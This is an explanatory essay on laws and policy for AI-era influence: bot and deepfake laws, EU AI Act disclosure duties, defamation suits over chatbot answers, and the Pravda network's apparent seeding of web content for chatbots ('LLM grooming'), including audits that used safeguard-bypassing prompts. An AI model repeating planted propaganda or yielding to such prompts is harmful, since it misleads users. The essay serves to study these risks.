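A website aimed at AI crawlers needs social media even less than these sites did. The upstream country's water ministry could publish thousands of accurate pages about the dam under its own name, in a format that crawlers read easily, without buying an advertisement or opening a social media account. Sites that conceal their origin, as some in the pro-Russian Pravda network do, are deceptive, but if their readers are crawlers, platforms may have no account to remove.

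The developer of a model can still keep the material out of its training data. Meta says it filters out content from known influence operations, so its investigations of fake accounts may help protect its models too. This works only for operations that someone has already identified. It would also be hard to justify excluding the ministry's site as an influence operation when the ministry has identified itself truthfully.

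### How much platforms still enforce and report

Meta's policy remains in force. The 2026 report, which mainly covers the first half of the year, describes about a dozen networks besides the original Doppelganger campaign. Since Meta began reporting, it has traced networks to 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). Reports have become less frequent, from monthly for parts of 2020, according to Meta's list of threat disruptions, to half-yearly in 2026. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) counted more than 50 takedowns in a year. The figures do not prove that enforcement has fallen, because the definition has changed and Meta says its public reports do not include every case.

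X is harder to assess. Before OpenAI published its findings, X appears to have suspended the accounts that had quoted the same post, so some enforcement continues. But X has no comprehensive public archive of ads, so DiResta had to infer from their view counts that the Pentagon-linked sites had advertised there. In October 2025, members of Congress had to ask platforms for figures on how common bots were.

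Other investigators still find networks of fake accounts. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a campaign that promoted the chipmaker Nvidia and opposed export controls, and traced it to an Israeli influence operation. But Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the US government was already reducing its efforts to expose influence campaigns by August 2025.

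### Bot farms and bot disclosure in American law

American authorities can act against some fake accounts directly. In July 2024 the Department of Justice disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm whose AI-generated personas posed as Americans and posted pro-Russian opinions on X. The Regulatory Review reports that the department has pursued foreign bot operations under money laundering statutes and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for US economic sanctions. These laws depend on foreign involvement or the movement of money, so they are of little use against a domestic network with lawful funding.

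A general federal ban on coordinated fake accounts would fill that gap, but it could harm some people who have good reasons to hide their names. François points out that anonymity and pseudonyms protect vulnerable speakers, and that banning them would do little to stop a well-funded intelligence service. The First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech from the government. It does not restrict Meta, a private company, in the same way, which is one reason Meta could adopt its rule so easily.

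Several states require disclosure instead. California's law, as François quoted it in 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in the state while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

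An operator who passed off an adaptive persona as human to win votes could break this law, but the state would have to find the operator to enforce it. The law probably would not cover a person who posted AI-written comments by hand. ChatGPT's answers about the dam would not break the law, because users know they are talking to a machine.

Even these limited laws may not last. In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review counts the bot-disclosure laws among the task force's targets.

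## 2019 to 2026: bans and labels for deepfakes

Texas and California passed the first U.S. state laws on election deepfakes in 2019. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. The Texas law made it a crime to create and publish a deceptive video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. California's law let candidates sue anyone who knowingly distributed a deceptive recording of them within 60 days of an election, unless the recording carried a disclosure.

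By September 2025, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. More than half of these laws applied only for a set number of days before an election, and most exempted material with a disclosure statement. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, finds no consensus among the states and no federal rules on AI in elections.

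A typical deepfake law applies only to a recording that is realistic, depicts an identifiable person and falsely appears authentic. The fake RTÉ bulletin about Catherine Connolly would meet all three conditions. A chatbot's answer about the dam would meet none of them, since it is accurate text that depicts nobody. The two laws that California passed in 2024 covered only "audio or visual media".

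These laws are hard to apply to slant, even in video. In August 2024 Kamala Harris's campaign posted a five-second clip of JD Vance conceding that Republicans are sometimes fairly accused of being anti-union. The clip ended just before Vance added "but not me and not Donald Trump". In *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), X Corp. asks how California's law would treat such a clip, which changes the meaning of Vance's remarks without altering any of the words heard.

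### California's rule for platforms

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 17 September 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, and AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against the people who distributed them. Both followed a dispute over a video that the political satirist Christopher Kohls had posted that July, in which an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but after Elon Musk reposted it on X, Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in their case history, *Kohls v. Bonta*, that they sued minutes after Newsom signed. X Corp., the video platform Rumble and the satire site The Babylon Bee also challenged the laws.

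AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. Any Californian could report a recording, and the platform had 36 hours to respond. The platform had to remove the recording within 72 hours of the report if, for example, the recording falsely showed a candidate saying something and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. This duty applied only if the platform knew that the recording met the law's conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact. The duty to remove began 120 days before an election, and a duty to label began six months before. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's decision could ask a court to order removal or labelling, but the law gave nobody a corresponding right to sue over a mistaken removal.

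On 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble were online services or that their users had supplied the videos, so the ruling depended on whether the law treated the platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because deciding whether to take down a post is a publisher's job and adding a label resembles editing. The reporting duty existed to support the removal and labeling duties, and it also conflicted with a separate part of Section 230 that protects services that give users tools for restricting objectionable material, because California could sue a platform whose tool it found inadequate.

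The result was not very surprising, since a state senate committee had predicted a Section 230 challenge before the law passed. Mendez also accepted that the platforms could hardly comply, because at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections alone, and a platform could not know everything each of them had or had not said.

The judgment of 20 August 2025 prohibits California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. The state then agreed with the other challengers not to enforce it against any service that Section 230 protects. Judge Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

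California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (No. 25-6138). It filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and the challengers answered on 11 March. Later that month, Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X Corp., counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. The case history by Kohls's lawyers lists no decision.

California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice and requires them to act on any reported recording the law covers. The state adds that platforms need not search for deepfakes themselves, and that they are liable for disobeying a statute rather than for publishing. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids exactly this removal of editorial choice, and that under the state's last argument no statute could ever conflict with Section 230. X Corp. seems to have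 the stronger argument on that last point, because courts have applied Section 230 to claims under other statutes.

Even if California won, AB 2655 would do little about the dam, because its process starts when a user reports a particular recording, and no user could report a lean. A win for X Corp. would also settle little about chatbots. Section 230 protects services from liability for what others provide, but a chatbot's developer may count as a provider of the chatbot's answers. That question arises in the defamation suits over AI answers.

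### California's rule for people who post

There was no platform to shield from AB 2839, so the court had to consider free speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, decided on 29 August 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down under the First Amendment. Because AB 2839 singled out speech by its subject, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would do. He also found that the law favored some viewpoints over others, since it covered deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not ones that flattered a candidate.

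California compared its law to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez found that it went well beyond both. AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely, while fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it. The law also let anyone who received the video sue, not just the injured person, as in defamation. California had therefore loosened two of the five elements, the affected person and the traceable effect, and the court counted this against the law. A legislature that wanted to cover diffuse influence would have to loosen them further.

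Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest. The state had pointed to robocalls, made before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice like President Biden's told people not to vote. But he thought narrower laws could deal with such cases, for example one limited to false statements about when and where to vote, or one that allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue.

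He also mentioned fact-checking as an alternative to bans, and cited an expert's evidence that X already offered it at scale through its user-written Community Notes and its chatbot Grok. This alternative depends a good deal on chatbots, and Grok's replies about the Pentagon-linked websites that Renée DiResta studied did not reveal the sites' government funding. If chatbots become a standard remedy for deceptive videos, a slant in their answers will also affect how people judge the videos.

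AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer, but the required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He rejected the state's comparison with campaign finance disclosures, which courts review less strictly, and held that the state cannot require even an accurate statement if the requirement is unduly burdensome.

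The law was also too vague. Mendez gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might lose the candidate some voters and win others, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate's prospects. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. If a speaker cannot predict the likely effect of one video, the same objection would apply more strongly to a rule about the likely effect of 1.2 million slightly different answers.

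The order protects only the named challengers, although other courts may follow its reasoning. Mendez criticized the breadth of one statute and suggested narrower versions that might survive.

### Minnesota's election law

Minnesota passed a criminal law on election deepfakes in 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces part of the text. The law applies to people who spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the depicted person's consent, if they know or reasonably should know it is a deepfake and intend to injure a candidate or influence the result.

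Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes in September 2024. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to suspend the law while their case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court refused because Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for the suspension. The decision does not mean that the law is constitutional.

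X Corp. has separately challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. According to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, Attorney General Keith Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss the company's amended complaint, arguing that X Corp. has not shown a credible threat of prosecution. If the judge agrees, the court would not decide the First Amendment question in that case.

### Banning a tool instead of a post

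In 2026 Minnesota took a different approach to "nudification", the use of AI to turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. Its law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create such images of an identifiable person. The attorney general can act against the company that offers the tool, even if nobody posts the result.

Grok's image tool was the immediate background to Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, which legislators approved by 197 votes to 1. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, sued to block the law on 27 July 2026, five days before it took effect.

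xAI argues that the law restricts protected expression and holds providers responsible for images that users create, even when the providers have safeguards. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI's lawyers also think the law could cover some consensual images. Ellison defends holding the companies that offer the tools responsible. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. By then, xAI had changed Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota.

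On 2 October 2026 the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked the law at xAI's request (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026), but the constitutional question remains open. Kosseff, in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026), explains that the state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a prohibited use, and that the law imposes strict liability, regardless of what the company knew or intended. The appeal may therefore settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before an AI company can be held liable.

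Whether a law requires knowledge also matters for diffuse influence. If the chatbot's slant on the dam began with newspaper paywalls, its developer may not have known about it, in which case a law that required knowledge would not apply. A strict liability law would apply, but Minnesota's is on hold even though it deals with a much more obvious harm.

The European Union has had a comparable ban since 2 December 2026 under the AI Act, its 2024 regulation of AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that legislators added the ban through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July. It covers AI systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people, and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safeguards against making them. A developer with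 reasonable safeguards therefore has a defence in the EU that Minnesota's law, on xAI's reading, does not offer.

Both bans apply before anyone publishes an image, so they are closer to rules about systems than a ban on posting deepfakes is. But they work because a single output can be plainly unlawful. An inspector can test a tool by asking it to undress a person in a photograph and checking the result. No such test exists for the dam example, because a good chatbot should be able to give each of the answers that together make up the lean.

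### Article 50 of the AI Act

For most other synthetic content, the EU requires disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use the systems in a professional capacity. Its main duties are as follows:

| Who | What the duty covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
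| Provider | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Cases where this is obvious |
| Provider | Marking synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin | Assistance with standard editing, and changes that do not substantially alter the user's input |
| Deployer | Disclosing that a deepfake is artificial | A lighter form of disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
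| Deployer | Disclosing that published text on matters of public interest is AI-generated or manipulated | Text that has had human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility |

The lighter rule for satire requires a deployer to disclose that the work contains a deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work's display or enjoyment. This avoids one of the faults Mendez found in California's law.

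The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, though the Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems on the market before then until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs. Article 50 is separate from the Act's rules on manipulation and on the largest models, and from its duties for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 50 is the first of the rules on deepfakes to cover plain text, but its duty to tell readers that AI wrote a text applies only to text published to inform the public. A news website that publishes AI-written summaries of the dispute must say so, unless an editor reviews them and the publisher takes responsibility. The duty does not cover a chatbot's private reply to someone who asks about the dam. For that reply, Article 50 requires only that the user know it comes from an AI system and that the provider mark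 the text so that software can detect it as AI-generated.

The exception for editors makes sense if the concern is unaccountable text, because an editor gives readers someone to complain to. It protects them less against a slant across many summaries. An editor who checks each summary for errors will find none, and is unlikely to count how many of the past year's summaries opened with the dam's electricity.

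AI editing of people's own posts mostly falls outside the duty to tell readers. Someone who clicks "Improve my post" for personal reasons is not a deployer under the Act. The provider's duty to mark the text might apply if the rewrite substantially altered the draft, as it arguably did in the example where a cautious remark about AI became an enthusiastic one. But readers would not learn from a machine-readable mark that the post had been changed.

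### Whether labels reduce persuasion

Gallegos and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy question, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

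The experiment used single messages in a survey, so it cannot rule out a small effect, or a larger one among people who see such labels every day. But it is fairly strong evidence against relying on "made by AI" as a warning. The result is also reasonable from the reader's side, since learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't make the argument better or worse.

Deepfakes are a different case, because a label on a fake recording gives the viewer a reason to disregard it altogether. But Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) that warnings did not fully work. Participants watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who accepted that the video was fake.

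The poll in Barry Keene's case over Canadian films had suggested a much stronger reaction to the label "political propaganda", but its respondents were predicting their own behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a measured change of opinion. The word "propaganda" also implies that somebody is trying to influence the audience, whereas "AI-generated" describes only how a text was made.

In the dam example, an AI label would be accurate on every answer, but it would be the same before and after the update that shifted the lean. To show readers the lean, the label would have to include the share of answers that open with each country's case, which can only be measured by auditing the outputs. Explaining the lean would require identifying its cause, which even the developer may not know.

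## 2023 to 2026: courts apply defamation law to AI answers

Defamation law covers plain text as well as video, and chatbots sometimes accuse real people of invented crimes. Such an accusation is a false statement about an identifiable person, but American claimants must still prove fault and usually harm, which is difficult when software wrote the statement.

### Three American suits

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of this. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

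One of Cason's three independent reasons was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) lists the circumstances she relied on. ChatGPT's replies had included a notice that it could not open the document, and OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors. Riehl also had the real complaint, and he found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was untrue.

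Walters also lost because he had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce false information. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to prevent errors industry-leading. He also conceded that he had suffered no harm. Goldman concludes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that such a weak case offers limited guidance for later ones.

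Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a stronger case. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, allegedly stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit, and the company alleges in its complaint that none of the pages Google cited mentioned one. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had backed out because of what they found on Google. One customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained the error.

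According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), these facts are much better for the claimant than those of earlier suits, because Wolf River appears to be a private figure and to have evidence of its losses. No court has ruled on the merits. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The 30 days began in March 2025, when Google received a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages. Wolf River has since estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

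Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 answers from its AI products. The answers included invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage a Delaware judge treats the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling does not settle that question.

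Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated statements admitting that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the AI on these points while arguing that it routinely produced falsehoods about him. Adams called the bias theory sensational but let it stand until the parties exchange evidence. A language model has no obvious source of information about how many people have read its answers or what its developer intended, so the admissions may also be fabricated.

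Starbuck is suing over the 22 false statements, not the alleged bias itself. He offers the bias as evidence of actual malice, along with Google's alleged failure to act on two letters that its legal department received in July and August 2025. If the bias had produced only accurate but unflattering answers, he would have no defamation claim.

### The Munich injunction

In Germany, a claimant who only wants a company to stop making a false statement does not have to prove fault. Two connected publishing companies in Munich relied on this rule in 2026. When someone searched for their shop, Verlagshaus24, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting AI Overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, frequent name changes and links to other firms. The first source it cited was a law firm's article unrelated to the publishers.

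The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and the publishers resubmitted the complaint through Google's online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The judgment from the Munich I Regional Court, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May 2026, though Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) gives 12 June. The court issued a preliminary injunction that prohibits Google from repeating eight claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages. Google said in June that it would appeal, and there appears to have been no appeal decision by early December.

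Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the disputed text no longer appeared. A newer overview even included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company that came up in similar contexts. The court disagreed because nobody could be certain the algorithms would not produce the old claims again. It took into account that AI answers vary, but its order still lists particular claims and reproduces the two overviews that contained them.

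### Warnings, and whose statement it is

In Georgia, OpenAI's warnings were part of the reason Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, and they also counted as evidence that OpenAI had not been reckless. Google argued similarly in Munich that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The Munich court answered that a person who makes a statement is not normally excused because others can check it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects the impression. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

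The facts also differed. Riehl received a specific notice and had the real document, whereas the Munich court found nothing in the overviews suggesting they might be unreliable. Adams declined to follow the Georgia ruling so early in the case because she had no evidence of which warnings readers of the answers about Starbuck had seen. Law360's *Google* (2026) reports that Google used the argument again in January, in an Illinois case over AI Overviews.

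The Munich court's view seems more convincing for general warnings, because readers can't use a sentence attached to every answer to work out which answers to doubt. A notice that ChatGPT could not open the document in question is much more useful, because it concerns the answer they are reading.

The Munich court also held that the overviews were Google's own statements. They had their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and Google alone controlled the algorithms. If the court had treated the overviews as ordinary search results, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, since no website had published the false claims. For the same reasons, Google could not rely on the Digital Services Act's protection for companies that host other people's content.

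The Georgia court did not need to decide whether ChatGPT's answer was OpenAI's own statement, because Walters's claim failed on other grounds. Quinn Emanuel says it is unsettled whether Section 230 applies to AI answers. Adams did not have to consider that question, because Google's motion challenged only publication, actual malice and damages.

German courts have not agreed on this either. On 1 June 2026 the Berlin II Regional Court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's pages. That case concerned trademark and unfair competition law, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), suggests that the Berlin approach better reflects how AI search works. But that approach fits poorly with cases like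 the Munich one, where the false claims did not appear on the summarized pages.

If other courts follow the Munich court, a claimant will at least know whom to sue. Web authors, search companies and developers may all have influenced an answer about the dam, but the company that presents it as its own would be responsible.

### From a false claim to a slightly more frequent slant

Whether that responsibility leads to liability depends on the answer. Suppose an invented solar installer called Brightfield objects to a chatbot's output, which could take any of these forms:

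1. **A false claim.** The chatbot tells a customer that the attorney general has sued Brightfield, which is untrue.
2. **An unfair but accurate summary.** Brightfield has 400 customer reviews, of which 30 are complaints. The chatbot correctly describes three complaints and leaves out the praise.
3. **A mild slant against the industry.** Someone asks whether rooftop solar is worth the money. The chatbot opens with hidden costs and pushy salespeople before it turns to the savings, and it names no firm.
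4. **The same slant in 3% more answers.** After an update, 53% of answers about rooftop solar open this way, up from 50%.

| Output | Statement | Person affected | Mark of unlawfulness | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Yes | Brightfield | Falsity, plus fault in the US | A cancelled contract |
| Accurate summary | Yes | Brightfield | None, unless it implies something false | A cancelled contract |
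| Slant against the industry | Yes | No identifiable firm | None | Very hard to trace to one firm |
| Slant in 3% more answers | None; only the frequency is new | No identifiable firm | None | Visible only in statistics |

If the company is responsible for its chatbot's answers, the speaker is the same in every version, but by the last version there is no new statement to attribute to the company.

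The accurate summary is the hardest version to judge. Under German law, people must generally put up with true statements of fact even when those statements hurt them. The Munich court did prohibit what it classed as an opinion, that the publishers were known for dubious practices, but only because the opinion rested on untrue facts. It refused to prohibit the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way, which it treated as a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. (The closing line of one overview came very close to making that claim, although it described a "scheme" rather than the publishers.)

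According to the court, an implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Brightfield might therefore win if readers of the summary could hardly avoid concluding that most of its customers complain, because that claim is factual and false. It would probably lose if the summary only made readers like the company less.

Once the chatbot stops naming Brightfield, the company has no claim of its own. In the Munich case, Google objected that one publisher's name was missing from the overviews and that the other's appeared only in brackets. The court found both identifiable. Even a passing mention can therefore be enough, but a general remark about an industry with many firms is not. Brightfield could still lose more business from the slant than from the unfair summary, since far more people are likely to ask about solar panels than about one installer.

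A court examining a single answer could not detect the update that raises the share from 50% to 53%. By the formula used for the dam example, an auditor would need about 4,350 answers from each version to have a good chance of detecting it.

### Whether suits over single errors improve the whole system

Schneier and Sanders argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) that liability also benefits people who don't sue. They cite tests in which about 10% of Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes, and calculate that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, so the real number is presumably lower. One overview falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing Google in Ontario. If such suits force Google to invest in making these errors extremely rare, every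 user gets a more accurate product.

This argument is persuasive for invented facts. The Munich court observed that Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on. A company that built such a check to avoid lawsuits might well run it on all its answers, and the check would catch an invented figure for the dam's electricity output as easily as an invented lawsuit.

Companies have less incentive to reduce errors if a warning is a complete defence. Goldman notes that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues by contrast that the Georgia ruling encourages companies to disclose their products' problems. But adding a warning costs much less than building a more accurate model. The ruling does leave some incentive to reduce errors, because Cason also gave OpenAI credit for its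 efforts to do so.

Checking answers against their sources would not remove the lean in the answers about the dam, because the sources support every answer. Defamation liability could even create a lean. Suppose a large construction firm built the dam and thousands of small farmers are losing water. A developer worried about defamation suits would have reason to tone down its chatbot's criticism of the firm, which could make the answers more favourable to the dam. None of the farmers could sue for defamation over an answer that played down the water shortage.

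A lawsuit over particular falsehoods may nevertheless have given one activist a say in how a model handles politics in general. Before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and according to reports that Quinn Emanuel cites, Meta agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. No court ordered this arrangement or examined whether Meta's model was biased, and the settlement terms are not public.

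## 2024 to 2026: evidence that propaganda reaches models through training data and web search

The false accusations in the defamation suits seem to have originated with the models. Chatbots also repeat false claims published by others, and some publishers may be writing such claims for chatbots to pick up. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, named this practice "LLM grooming". Its main example was a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth.

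### The Pravda network

The network appeared in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the French government agency Viginum first identified it in February 2024. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counted about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the network. The sites republish Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and official statements, and do no original reporting. The American Sunlight Project estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year.

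Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. One English-language site drew an average of 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. This mismatch between output and audience is the main reason to think that the operators are writing for machines. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan was known for a different set of sites, which posed as local newspapers, so his remark is weak evidence of what Pravda's operators intend.

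### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts raised each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request designed to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions for getting around the model's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban, although Ukraine had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

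*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study in Harvard's Misinformation Review, reported a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

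Much of the gap probably comes from scoring. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation even if it repeats a false claim "only with a caveat urging caution", for example by saying that some reports describe a ban on Truth Social but readers should treat them with caution. The Misinformation Review study counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. If five answers in 100 confirmed a claim and another 15 repeated it with a caution, NewsGuard's method would give 20% and the other study's method 5%. About a third of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting a false claim hedged in this way, presenting its sites as part of a landscape of "conflicting reports".

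The questions differed too. A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for misinformation outright, which is a fair test of a model's safeguards but a poor guide to what an ordinary reader sees. The Misinformation Review study reused five of NewsGuard's questions and added three about claims that major outlets had already debunked and five about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked. It also tested only four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots. NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot, so readers cannot check whether those four did better than the other six.

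The Misinformation Review study criticises NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it offers AI companies a data feed of debunked claims. Its critics call their own work preliminary, though, and they used only 13 questions. Repeating the questions shows how much the answers vary by chance, but doesn't cover more topics.

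### Data voids

The Misinformation Review study attributes most of the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which good sources are scarce. Of the 34 citations, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 in answers to the researchers' obscure ones. The obscure questions matched Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, its sites would have appeared in answers to all types of question.

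*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a false story that several chatbots repeated. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military has no such instructor. Nobody else had any reason to write about him, so a chatbot that searched for his name would find mostly the invented story. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the Bucha massacre, which news organisations had covered extensively, all except China's DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity.

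Data voids and grooming are largely compatible explanations, since somebody may publish a page to groom chatbots, which then pick it up because of a void. The Misinformation Review study acknowledges that people can create voids artificially. Its evidence is stronger against the idea that Pravda has changed what chatbots say about the war in general. This matters for the law because the story about Hansen is an identifiable false statement, whereas a general shift in how chatbots describe the war would not be.

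The weakness persisted in a later test. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Each model repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of its answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those cases and Mistral in 20%.

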